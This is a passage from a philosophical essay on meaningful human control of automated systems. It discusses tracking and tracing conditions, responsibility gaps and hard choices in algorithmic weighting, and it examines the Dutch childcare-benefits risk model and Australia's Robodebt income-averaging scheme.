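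### Does "at least one human" invite scapegoats?

A company might try to meet the condition by appointing someone to take the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The legal process treated the operator on board as the person in control, because she could have intervened and did not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this too simple. They think Uber deserves at least some of the blame for choosing to test features on public roads before they were safe, and so do the state's authorities for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies.

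Defenders of the condition can reply that appointing someone is not enough to satisfy it. Kozlovski points out that the responsible person must be trained for the job, and the system must make it technically feasible for them to act. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the aim as a fair distribution of blame, which rules out both scapegoating and impunity. A driver who could not realistically have stayed alert for hours fails the condition even if her contract clearly makes her responsible.

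This answers the objection that the theory justifies scapegoating, but "at least one" is still a weak requirement. A company could meet the condition as worded by training one safety driver very well while keeping its directors ignorant of the car's faults. The person with the least power would then carry most of the blame. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require understanding from everyone who makes important decisions about the system.

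### Would a strict reading ban autonomy?

Wood (2026) argues that some versions of meaningful human control are in effect a ban on autonomous weapons. If a person must approve or oversee each attack, no weapon that chooses its own targets can meet the requirement, including anti-missile systems already in use.

Tracing doesn't require such oversight, since responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision. Wood also thinks people can exercise control in advance by limiting what a machine can do. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. If an anti-tank weapon can't tell tanks from heavy farm machinery, its users can keep it away from farmland or send it out only at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks may still be out.

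This is a good reply to the view that control needs constant supervision, but it works only under certain conditions. Wood assumes that users act in good faith and know the weapon's limits, so someone still has to meet (a). He also excludes machines that keep learning after deployment. His limits suit a machine with a narrow job, because its users can list most of the things it might confuse with a tank.

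Wood also objects that the 2018 theory demands too much of machines. A thermostat may cool an office when a colleague with a medical condition visits, because it can't respond to the moral reason to keep the room warm. Yet it is under its owner's control, and an owner who forgets to adjust it is negligent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept most of this, because their conditions apply to the owner and the thermostat together. The thermostat doesn't need to recognise the reason if the owner can recognise it and act in time.

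### Is risk a better target than responsibility?

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that responsibility gaps do not exist. When a machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame or somebody deserves it indirectly, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the idea of such a gap is contradictory. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting but it is impossible to blame any human. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can only be a reason to do something if it is possible to do it. The two parts of the definition therefore cannot both be true.

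The argument succeeds only against that definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is a gap in the case of the programmers and commanders because no one satisfies the tracing condition, and they can say so without claiming that blame is fitting. Veluwenkamp has since taken a milder position in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), which calls the present concept defective but proposes to divide it into two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

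Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's positive proposal is more useful. They want to look for control gaps, which are shortfalls of control that leave a system's risks unacceptably high, whether or not anyone can be blamed. They compare the drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes. She was not negligent, and society accepts the risk she posed. The drunk driver had a control gap as soon as he set off, even if he got home without hitting anyone. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, because people forgive some flaws in each other as part of being human.

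The drunk driver also shows that tracing can establish responsibility without establishing control. His responsibility traces back to his drinking, but he did not have the car under control. Philosophers first used tracing to explain why people are responsible even though they have lost control, so it cannot show that anyone has control now. The manager who knowingly releases an unpredictable car is likewise responsible but not in control. The theory has to rely on the tracking condition to exclude such cases, because an unpredictable car will not reliably respond to anyone's reasons.

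Risk cannot fully replace responsibility, however, because somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that society can accept some harms for which nobody is culpable, such as the collapse of a well-built bridge, if the risk is fairly shared and as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some of these responsibility gaps are acceptable, but object that "as low as technology allows" may leave engineers to set the standard themselves. They point out that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to judge medical negligence, partly because those opinions may reflect the profession's interests.

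The two approaches also overlap in practice. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps, and they compare it to meta-task responsibility. People can carry out that duty only if they know the system's limits and that the duty is theirs, and these conditions are very like (a) and (b). Meaningful human control is one of their four ways to close a gap. The others are making the machine itself a moral agent, adding safety barriers, and restricting where and how the machine operates.

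### Too many meanings, too many purposes

Another criticism, familiar from the weapons debate, is that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too broad to guide anyone. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes how Scott Robbins examines the words "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately to show how many things the phrase can mean. Jovana Davidovic argues that people who call for human control often fail to say what they want it for, and that different purposes may need different institutions.

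Robbins's criticism weakens the phrase "meaningful human control" more than it weakens conditions (a) and (b). Whatever else people mean by "meaningful", the two conditions are definite enough to show what went wrong between the programmers and the commanders.

Davidovic's point is harder to answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves say that control should avoid unreasonable risks, preserve human responsibility and give people somewhere to turn when things go wrong. These purposes can conflict. An operator who supervises a reliable machine gives victims someone to turn to, but may make the machine less safe by intervening at the wrong moment. An organisation therefore has to decide what it wants from human control before it can say who needs to understand what.

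### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the purposes more specific by distinguishing four responsibility gaps. Their terms differ slightly from Kozlovski's. Their "culpability" is roughly his "accountability", and their two kinds of "accountability" are closer to his "answerability".

| Gap | What is missing | What tracing asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for an avoidable harm | A person with both the knowledge and the motivation to prevent it |
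| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part in a decision to others | For example, a doctor who understands the diagnostic software well enough to discuss its result with a patient |
| Public accountability | Someone who can explain a public body's actions to citizens | Officials who understand the system themselves and do not leave this to contractors |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | Training, opportunity and incentives for designers, managers and users |

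Tracing helps most with the culpability gap, but it cannot close even that gap completely. Many people may each make a mistake too small to deserve much blame, and together cause a disaster. This happened in large organisations long before machine learning. Software makes it more common by adding contributors and making their contributions harder to see.

Moral accountability requires more than one suitable person. If only one of the 200 doctors who use the software at a hospital understands it, the tracing condition may hold for the hospital, but most patients will get no proper explanation. Public accountability can also fail because a private supplier may refuse to disclose how its product works, which leaves even well-trained officials unable to explain it.

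The active responsibility gap takes two forms. A manager may believe that her job is to make convenient products and that their effects on privacy are somebody else's concern. A soldier may know that he must use a weapon lawfully, but lack the training or the strength to resist pressure from his superiors. An explanation of her duties might help the manager, but the soldier needs practice and an institution that supports him when he refuses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope for a "culture of responsibility" like the safety culture that aviation built up over many years. They present this as a sketch for later work and do not show that any organisation has closed its gaps this way.

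### Four properties to check

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can work with. They illustrated the properties with a self-driving car that needs a driver ready to take over, and a system that scores job applicants' video interviews on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice.

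First, the system should have an explicit moral operational design domain and stay inside it. The hiring software's designers would have to record the employer's wish to reduce discrimination, the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves, and any conflict between the two. The boundaries will remain unclear, so people have to decide when the system may cross them.

The people and the software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. It is dangerous for a driver to think the car is in control while its software treats the driver as in control. The hiring software has a similar problem if it measures "creativity" in a way the employer would not recognise.

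A third property concerns the match between what people can do and what others expect of them. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A driver has the authority to take the wheel at any time but little ability to avoid a crash if the car's alarm sounds at the last second. A manager who signs off the software's recommendations without assessing the applicants has authority over hiring but isn't really exercising it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues include this property partly to stop people from becoming ethical or legal scapegoats.

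Finally, the system's actions should be explicitly linked to the decisions of people who know they are morally responsible. The forward link requires anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system to be aware of their responsibility at the time. The backward link requires that others can readily identify the human decisions that led to any consequence, so decisions about design, use and policy must be recorded. The group admits that it is asking for more than the original tracing condition does, but without such records nobody could check whether that condition holds.

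In the case of the programmers and the commanders, the second property would have exposed the commanders' misunderstanding of the weapon, and the forward link would have made the programmers aware of their part in what it did. The backward link needs to be combined with the third property, because a perfect record of who approved what also makes it easy to blame the people it names, including those who had no real choice.

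All four properties come in degrees, and the group gives no general threshold for any of them. It developed them through structured brainstorming and did not test them on working systems. In its view, a system that completely lacks one of the properties is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee that control.

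## Whose reasons should a system track, and what if they conflict?

The tracking condition refers to human moral reasons but doesn't specify whose. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, a system can be unresponsive to its operator and still be under meaningful human control if it responds well enough to someone else, such as a designer or a legislator. A lift that will not move when overloaded doesn't respond to the people inside, but it does respond to the reasons of the engineers and regulators who set the limit. The two philosophers regard such control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

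### The unlawful commander

The clearest example is the commander described earlier, who knew her weapon could not comply with the laws of war and used it anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that her attack meets both conditions. It meets the tracing condition because she understands the weapon's limits and is clearly culpable. It also meets the tracking condition, since the weapon responds to her reasons and to the features of the surroundings she wants it to respond to.

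The second verdict depends on treating the commander as part of the system. The weapon alone does not track the reason to spare civilians, because it cannot tell them apart from soldiers. But if the commander had wanted to spare civilians, she would have chosen a different weapon, so she and the weapon together do track that reason, at least until she launches.

The verdict is harder to reconcile with the requirement that the reasons be the *relevant moral* ones. The laws of war are surely relevant to any attack, and nothing in this one responded to them. The two philosophers write that the weapon tracks the "(wrong) relevant moral reasons" of the person who deploys it, which seems to make her reasons relevant simply because she is in command. Yet for cars, they suggest putting the traffic rules ahead of a driver's own reading of them. If public rules take priority there, it is unclear why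 they don't also take priority over the commander's reasons.

One solution is to say whose control is meant. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines meaningful human control as control *by a particular agent*, of the kind that makes that agent morally responsible. On this definition, the commander can control the weapon even if the state that ordered her to obey the law does not. The same can happen outside war. If an official rigs the software that allocates council flats so that his friends get them, the council has lost control of the software to him. An auditor would miss this if she asked only whether a human was in control.

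### Motivating and normative reasons

"A person's reasons" can also mean two things. A motivating reason is what a person believes they are acting on. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, whether or not anyone notices it. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. That belief and desire are her motivating reason. If it doesn't rain, she had no normative reason to take the umbrella.

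The 2018 definition does not specify which kind of reason a system should track. Later writers mostly assumed motivating reasons, and some defined a reason as anything that can motivate and explain behaviour, including intentions and plans. The scale of proximal and distal reasons doesn't settle the matter, because a driver can be wrong about distal reasons, such as her career plans, as well as proximal ones, such as which turning to take next.

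Veluwenkamp argues that the theory needs normative reasons because Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility needs them. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it. But she lacks control because she cannot act on the facts that count against taking it, such as the better life she would have if she stopped. If acting on motivating reasons were enough for control, both the addict and someone under hypnosis would have it.

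This is convincing about the addict, but it makes the commander's case harder to explain. The normative reasons against her attack made no difference to what happened, so the system did not track them. Yet she is responsible, as ordinary criminals are, because she *could* have responded to those reasons and chose not to. Fischer and Ravizza can say this because they require only a capacity to respond. Tracking in Nozick's sense requires behaviour to actually change with the reasons, and most wrongdoers do not meet that condition.

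Kozlovski makes the more practical objection that people sometimes want machines to act on bad reasons. Few would mind if a car would not drive over a neighbour's flower bed for its owner's revenge, but many would mind if it would not take a gambler to the casino. Veluwenkamp could reply that a person's right to run their own life is itself a normative reason for the car to go. That would save his view, but designers would still have to work out how far the right extends.

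### Reasons that belong to everyone

Normative reasons create a further problem if they are the same for everyone. Suppose that you have a reason to visit your mother. If the reason is that she is *your* mother, it is agent-relative, and a stranger does not share it. If the reason is only that the visit would produce happiness, it is agent-neutral, and producing as much happiness for somebody else would count just as strongly. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are of the second kind. Veluwenkamp builds an argument on this distinction:

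1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.
4. So the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

He supports the first premise with an imaginary definition on which a weapon is under control if it always minimises casualties. That aim is worthy, but the definition doesn't help identify who should be held responsible if the weapon kills somebody unjustly. For the second premise, he cites advocates of the theory, some of whom have written that drivers are responsible to the extent that a vehicle responds to their intentions. The third is easiest to see with a car that brakes for a child. The driver, the designer and the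 regulator all have the child's safety as a reason, so the braking shows that the car tracks that reason but not which of them controls the car.

Veluwenkamp sees three options for defenders of the theory. They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but then they would have to reject many versions of consequentialism. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they would lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account. The third option, which he prefers, is to give up the second premise, so that tracking only ensures that the system responds to the right reasons and tracing alone determines who is responsible.

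This reading handles the commander's case well, since she is responsible through tracing even though her weapon did not respond to the reasons that mattered. But it weakens the link between the system and any actual person. The software that distributes medical supplies fairly does not respond to the health service. If it followed the normative reasons, and an engineer understood it and accepted responsibility for it, it would seem to meet both conditions on this reading. Yet nobody could change what it does, so it would hardly be under *human control*.

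### Do role duties solve the problem?

Baum and colleagues agree that systems should track normative reasons, but they think many of these reasons belong to a particular person because of her role. Their example is the head of a research group who uses software to manage her correspondence. She is the principal, the person on whose behalf the system acts. As a supervisor, she has a duty to make time for her students that a passing colleague does not have. The rule that unpublished work is confidential may rest on reasons that apply to everybody, but it binds her as a member of her institution. So when the software protects her time for students, it tracks *her* reasons.

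The reply has the advantage that it doesn't depend on refuting utilitarianism, because a utilitarian can agree that people do better overall when particular individuals have particular duties. But a role may identify an office rather than a person. If 50 caseworkers have the same duties, knowing that software tracks those duties doesn't tell us which caseworker should answer for a decision.

Conflicting duties are a harder test for the role-based reply. In an invented case, Ruth runs a city's housing department and also sits on its child protection board. As head of housing, she must follow the waiting list, which the council introduced to stop people from getting flats through influence. As a board member, she must act when a child is in danger. One flat is free. The family at the top of the list has waited six years, and a family further down has a child who is unsafe in their current home.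 Whichever family the software chooses, it acts on one of Ruth's reasons. The role-based reply is right that the software is hers, but it gives no way to tell whether the software did what it should.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that roles conflict and expect the principal to set priorities explicitly. They also expect her to discover some conflicts only when she reviews what the system has done. Discovering a conflict that late may be tolerable when the system is managing an inbox, but it is much less tolerable when a family has already lost the flat.

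Suppose Ruth runs housing and Daniel runs child protection. If the software follows the list, it tracks Ruth's reasons, so responsibility seems to fall on her, although she did what her job required and the harm lies in Daniel's area. If it gives the flat to the child's family, it tracks Daniel's reasons, although he may never have seen the software. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal and leave systems with several principals, or with an institution as principal, for later work, so their account doesn't cover much of government.

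### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski argues that when reasons conflict, such as six years of waiting and the danger to the child, there is often no answer to which matters more, however wise the person weighing them. He calls a choice underdetermined when the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good.

In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Suppose that neither seems better. A standard test, which Wang (2025) describes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, suggests that they aren't equally good either. If the lawyer's salary rose slightly, the legal career would be better than it was before, so if it had been exactly as good as music, it would now be better than music. Yet most people in this position would still be undecided, so the two careers were not equal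 to begin with.

Even if the person knew exactly how both careers would turn out, they might still find no best choice. A minority of philosophers think there is always a correct answer, even if people sometimes can't know it. This disagreement makes little difference to software design, since developers can't program in an answer that nobody knows.

Even when reasons underdetermine a choice, they can rule some options out. There is no unit for measuring justice, but as Kozlovski says, rejecting immigrants because of their names is clearly less just than setting fair quotas. The difficulty arises among defensible options. He gives the example of an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages, who must balance justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. Software could assign a number to each consideration and calculate a best response, but he thinks the precision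 would be absurd.

### What this does to tracking and tracing

In Kozlovski's hiring case, the executive Herbert rejected April because biased software told him to. There was a mistake to find, even though Herbert could not see it. Underdetermination makes trouble even without a mistake. Suppose, in an invented extension of the case, that the software is unbiased and gives each applicant marks out of ten. Abigail gets 9 for experience and 6 for promise, and April gets 6 and 9. The software computes

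score = *w* × experience + (1 − *w*) × promise

where *w* is the weight on experience. The last column shows April's score if both her marks were 0.1 higher.

| Weight on experience (*w*) | Abigail | April | April, slightly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

If any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, the same software can recommend either woman and still respond properly to the reasons. This is a problem for tracking, because testers no longer know which response is right. If they improve April's marks slightly, the recommendation changes from a tie to April at a weight of 0.5 and remains Abigail at 0.6, but neither result is an error. Testers can still catch software that counts an applicant's ethnicity against her, but they cannot show that a weight of 0.6 tracks the company's reasons unless somebody at the company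 has decided how much experience matters.

Tracing the decision means finding out who chose Abigail. Herbert signed the letter, but the weight determined the choice, and an engineer may have set it to 0.6 because the results looked sensible. Kozlovski thinks access to the software's reasons may be enough for accountability, since Herbert can then check that none were clearly bad. Answering to April is harder. If he tells her that Abigail had more experience, she can reply that she herself had more promise. Kozlovski compares this to a meal planner that recommends a banana because it is creamy but can't provide a reason why creaminess should count for more than the sweetness of a pear.

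Herbert also has little reason to overrule the software, because its recommendation is reasonable. Kozlovski warns that people in Herbert's position may stop contesting such recommendations and lose their sense that the decisions are theirs. Better explanations will not solve this, because even if the software disclosed the weight, Herbert would only learn that someone else had made the judgement he was supposed to make.

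### Returning hard cases to a person

One remedy is for the software to pass such cases to a person without making a recommendation. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for building verifiable ethical rules into AI, says that when the rules do not decide between two actions, the system should report this and may ask for human input, because a hidden tie-breaker would give a false impression of certainty. However, the proposed system would detect only exact ties, in which two actions break the same rules at every level of priority. If the designers have ranked the protection of life above truthfulness, the ranking settles every conflict between the two, including any that a thoughtful person would find hard.

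Wang explains why detection is difficult in general. Software that adds up weighted scores always produces a winner or a tie. Pareto optimisation instead lists every option that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. That list is too long to be a useful warning, because it can include pairs where the choice is easy. For example, it could include both saving a thousand lives and eating a piece of cake, because eating the cake is better in one respect, the pleasure of eating it.

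Wang suggests running several versions of the scoring with slightly different weights and treating the choice as hard when their recommendations differ. In the hiring example, the versions at 0.4 and 0.6 recommend different women, and they still do after April's small improvement, as they should if the choice is underdetermined. But somebody has to decide which weights are reasonable. If the engineer had allowed only weights between 0.55 and 0.6, every version would have recommended Abigail, and Herbert would have received no warning.

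Language models can say that a choice is hard, but at least the older ones seldom did. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive a kidney. Across 14 choices, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for eight models. The models also rarely chose a coin toss when offered one. This is stronger evidence that they showed little indecision than the percentages are, because a group can disagree even if none of its members finds the choice hard. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision, though not in quite the same cases as people.

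Detecting hard cases would not be enough if they were very common. Suppose an office makes 2,000 decisions a week and flags a tenth of them for review. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 100 hours, which three caseworkers could manage. If the office flagged half, they would take 500 hours. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which argues that fixed values are not enough to align AI, objects that asking people about every such decision does not scale.

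The person who receives the case also has to make a real choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose view Kozlovski discusses, thinks that when reasons don't settle the matter, people can commit themselves to an option and thereby create a new reason for it. Herbert could decide that his company will favour promise over experience, tell both applicants so and stand by it next time. That would make the decision his, which just clicking "approve" would not. Chang sees such commitments as a way for people to shape who they are. This suits the clarinettist better than the head of a housing department, who should not use decisions about other people's homes to express her identity.

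### Settling the trade-off in advance

Public bodies can instead choose one reasonable weighting beforehand and apply it to everyone. This is a case of what Kozlovski calls precisification, which means picking one of several legitimate readings of a standard. Wang describes how researchers prepared such a choice for the allocation of donated livers in the United States. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the longer transport puts the organ at greater risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and distances for each. They could then rule out any policy that was worse than another in some respect and better in none, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

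This is probably the best remedy for decisions that recur. Once policymakers have chosen, the software has a definite priority to track, and a patient who objects knows who set it. The choice is still partly arbitrary, but it is the same for everyone and people can challenge it openly. The remedy does little for cases nobody anticipated, so an office would still need staff who can depart from the rule.

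Whoever sets the weights also gains power over everyone else. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies Chang's idea to groups with different stakes in a system, and describes a "politics of hard choices" in which these groups compete for power over how the choices are resolved. If a supplier's engineers set the weights during testing, they resolve those choices before the people affected hear about them.

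### Why public decisions are harder than driving

Driving involves hard choices. Wang notes that a self-driving car's planning software repeatedly combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single score. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims the result is a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. A car may well make more such trade-offs in an hour than a housing office makes in a year. But most involve small differences in speed or distance, and nearly everyone on the road wants to avoid a crash. Traffic law also settles many conflicts between road users.

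A larger share of public decisions involves a serious conflict. When one family gets a flat, another does not, and both may have a good claim. *The Specification Trap* cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as equality, justice and mercy can't be measured on a common scale. A benefits office has to choose between equal treatment and mercy whenever someone misses a deadline because of a death in the family. States also divide duties between departments, courts and auditors so that no single official's reasons prevail. Conflicts like the one between Ruth and Daniel are therefore a normal part of government. Wang points out that even the norms of a single role can leave a choice open.

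Public bodies do have the advantage of time. Wang warns that handing every hard choice to a car's driver would defeat the purpose of automation and could be dangerous. A housing office can usually hold a case until the next day, provided that its software identifies the case as hard and someone with the authority to decide it is available.

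## Do the conditions hold in automated public administration?

In the 2010s, the Dutch and Australian governments both used software to find people who might have received too much in benefits. Both had time to check each case, but both demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing. Public inquiries later described in detail what went wrong, so the two cases are a good test of tracking and tracing outside war. In the Netherlands the software selected which files an official would examine, while in Australia it calculated the debt.

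### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for families on low incomes, and settles the exact amount afterwards. From April 2013 to November 2019 the benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, ran a computer model every month to look for errors in claims for childcare and rent benefits. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the finance ministry, explains how the model worked.

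The model scored each new claim, or change to a claim, from 0 to 1. Staff had chosen the indicators, and the model learned their weights from thousands of claims that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. For childcare, the indicators included the type of care, the distance between home and nursery, income, benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. More than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. The agency sent officials the highest-scoring claims, as many as they had time to check.

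One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and a "no" raised the score. The agency added it partly because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had found more mistakes in foreigners' claims. Its weight shrank as the model received more correct claims from non-citizens, possibly because the agency had begun to publish help in other languages. The agency dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, and the Dutch data protection authority later ruled that its use had been unlawful and discriminatory. Dropping it did not remove all the information about citizenship, because the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which helps to show how long they have lived in the country, according to a second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022).

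A case summary from the University of Antwerp says that people whom the model flagged lost their benefits without any human assessment. The ministry's letters contradict this. An official checked each selected claim against the law, and a new applicant received nothing during the check, sometimes for months. The official could ask for documents and, if something was missing, stop the benefit and reclaim what the agency had already paid. Until the end of 2019, a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution could be enough reason to do so.

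Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the consequences. Poorer families had received more, so they had to repay more, often tens of thousands of euros. If the agency suspected fraud and the debt was above €3,000, it automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and the family could not repay in instalments. Some parents lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages broke down. According to *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022), the government later concluded that it had given this label to 25,000 to 35,000 people and that 94% of the labels were wrong. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

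### How much of the harm came from the model?

The best evidence is Dienst Toeslagen's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model selected almost 93,000 claims (about 26,000 for childcare and 67,000 for rent) from more than 80,000 people, and officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. The state has since recognised about 5,500 of these people as victims of the scandal. That number is equal to about 16% to 22% of the 25,000 to 35,000 people who received the label. The two counts measure different things, but they suggest that most victims came to officials' attention other than through the model.

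The agency also compared 1,200 files the model had selected with 1,200 that staff had examined for other reasons. For childcare, the comparison group consisted of people with high benefits, whom the agency had long considered risky. Officials treated the two groups much alike, though they telephoned somebody about the claim slightly more often when the model had selected it (140 files against 83). Excluding files the researchers chose because the applicant was a known victim, 146 of 500 childcare applicants in the model's group were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group.

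This is good evidence that a computer picking the file didn't make officials harsher, but weaker evidence about the effect of being picked. The researchers took fixed numbers of files for each outcome, such as "stopped" or "increased", so the samples can't show whether files the model selected ended badly more often. They also didn't judge whether any decision was right. The comparison wasn't fully independent, because the agency had also used the model's data preparation to find people with high benefits. Two outside professors did check the design and results.

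The study also shows that the agency broke its own rules. The law required it to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for lack of documents, but in some processes it did both at the same time. In a sample of 100 childcare files that the model had selected and that ended with the benefit stopped, officials had asked for documents in 92 cases and received no complete reply in 88. They sent a reminder in six of those 88. Parents may not answer a letter because they aren't entitled to the money, but also because they moved house, fell ill or didn't understand Dutch. The office treated silence as evidence against the parent, an error similar to the husky classifier's reliance on snow, but one that didn't depend on software.

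The model caused a different part of the harm. It subjected single parents, people on low incomes and non-citizens to more checks and longer waits than others, and some of this was discriminatory. But officials could also discriminate without the model. After a warning about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, staff searched their databases and investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

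### What the Sattlegger study found

Sattlegger and colleagues asked who had which duties in this system, and whether those people were able to carry them out. They collected government reports and independent inquiries and coded the text using categories fixed in advance. Most of the categories come from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who understands responsibility as a duty to see to it that something happens. The last is van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility.

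| Duty | What it requires | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Task | See to it that a result comes about | The agency had to pay and recover benefits, and ministers wanted it to fight fraud efficiently |
| Negative task | Do no harm in the process | The developers included citizenship as a sign of risk |
| Self-monitoring | Keep checking that the process works, and change it if not | The model changed its weights without enough human understanding |
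| Supervisory | See to it that others do their part | The researchers saw no sign that managers had evaluated and redesigned the model |
| Meta-task | Put people in a position to do their duties | Officials lacked information about the model and freedom to depart from the rules |

The researchers also asked whether each group met three conditions for responsibility, namely moral agency, freedom and knowledge. They concluded that the developers, the officials and the parents all fell short in some way. They could not identify which individuals had failed in their meta-task responsibility, so they had to name departments instead. They inferred that governments must assign these duties before a system goes into use.

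The recommendation is sensible, but the study supports it less than it may seem to. The researchers chose one case because it had gone badly and analysed it using categories they had already picked, so the study illustrates the framework rather than testing it. They relied on documents and interviewed nobody. As they acknowledge, reports written about an organisation make it hard to tell individuals apart, so their failure to find a responsible person may reflect the documents as much as the agency. The finding about managers is also slightly too strong. The Ministerie van Financiën says that the agency did evaluate the model's technical performance and its yield, but hardly considered its purpose or its results as a whole. Sattlegger and colleagues also write that the harm came mainly from harsh enforcement, which they had not set out to study.

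### Officials who depend on a system

The study also revives an argument that van den Hoven made in 1998 about officials who work with decision-support systems. Suppose a system flags a claim as probably fraudulent. The official handling it can't see how the system reached this result, and everything she knows about the claim comes from the same system. She has a feeling that the claimant is honest. If she overrules the system and is wrong, she can cite only that feeling in her defence, whereas if she follows it and is wrong, she can say that she relied on a tool built from thousands of cases. The rules may allow her to overrule the system, but she has no independent grounds to do it, so following the system is the only choice she could justify.

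Van den Hoven's answer, as with the pilot and the collision-avoidance system, is that an official should check the system before she agrees to work with it, and more thoroughly the more harm an error could do. The argument fits many offices better than it fits a cockpit, because a pilot can at least look out of the window to check what the system tells her, while many officials have no independent way to check a system as they use it.

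It fits the Dutch case only in part. Sattlegger and colleagues say that officials saw the risk score without any explanation. The Ministerie van Financiën says they knew neither the score nor the reason for selection. If the ministry is right, an official may have been suspicious of a file just because she had been given it, but she then checked the documents herself. She could see that a signature was missing, but she wasn't allowed to treat that as a small mistake. Some officials had independent grounds for a different decision but no power to act on them. They told their managers that the procedure was hurting people and that they could do nothing to help.

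Greater discretion would therefore have helped them more than further information about the model. Van den Hoven's argument applies more strongly where an office stops collecting its own evidence, as happened in Australia.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to identify people who had under-reported their income while on benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave yearly totals. Where the social security agency had no better information, the software divided the yearly total by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

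Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from January to June, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
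| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | not claimed | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

The software concludes that Mia owes 13 × A$400, or A$5,200. She owes nothing.

Suppose that Noah earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and, during the second half, claimed the full benefit while reporting no income. His tax record also shows A$26,000, but he does owe A$5,200. Any calculation that uses only the yearly total will give the same result for Mia and Noah. In Nozick's terms, the scheme fails the third condition, because it would report a debt even if there were none. It gives the right answer for people with steady incomes, but many people claim benefits because their income isn't steady.

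Before the scheme, staff had investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt sent people a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If they did not answer, or confirmed a yearly total that was accurate, the software could average it and raise a debt without anyone looking at the case. People had to find old payslips to prove that they did not owe the money. These changes also let the agency go from reviewing roughly 20,000 cases a year to soon starting about that many a week.

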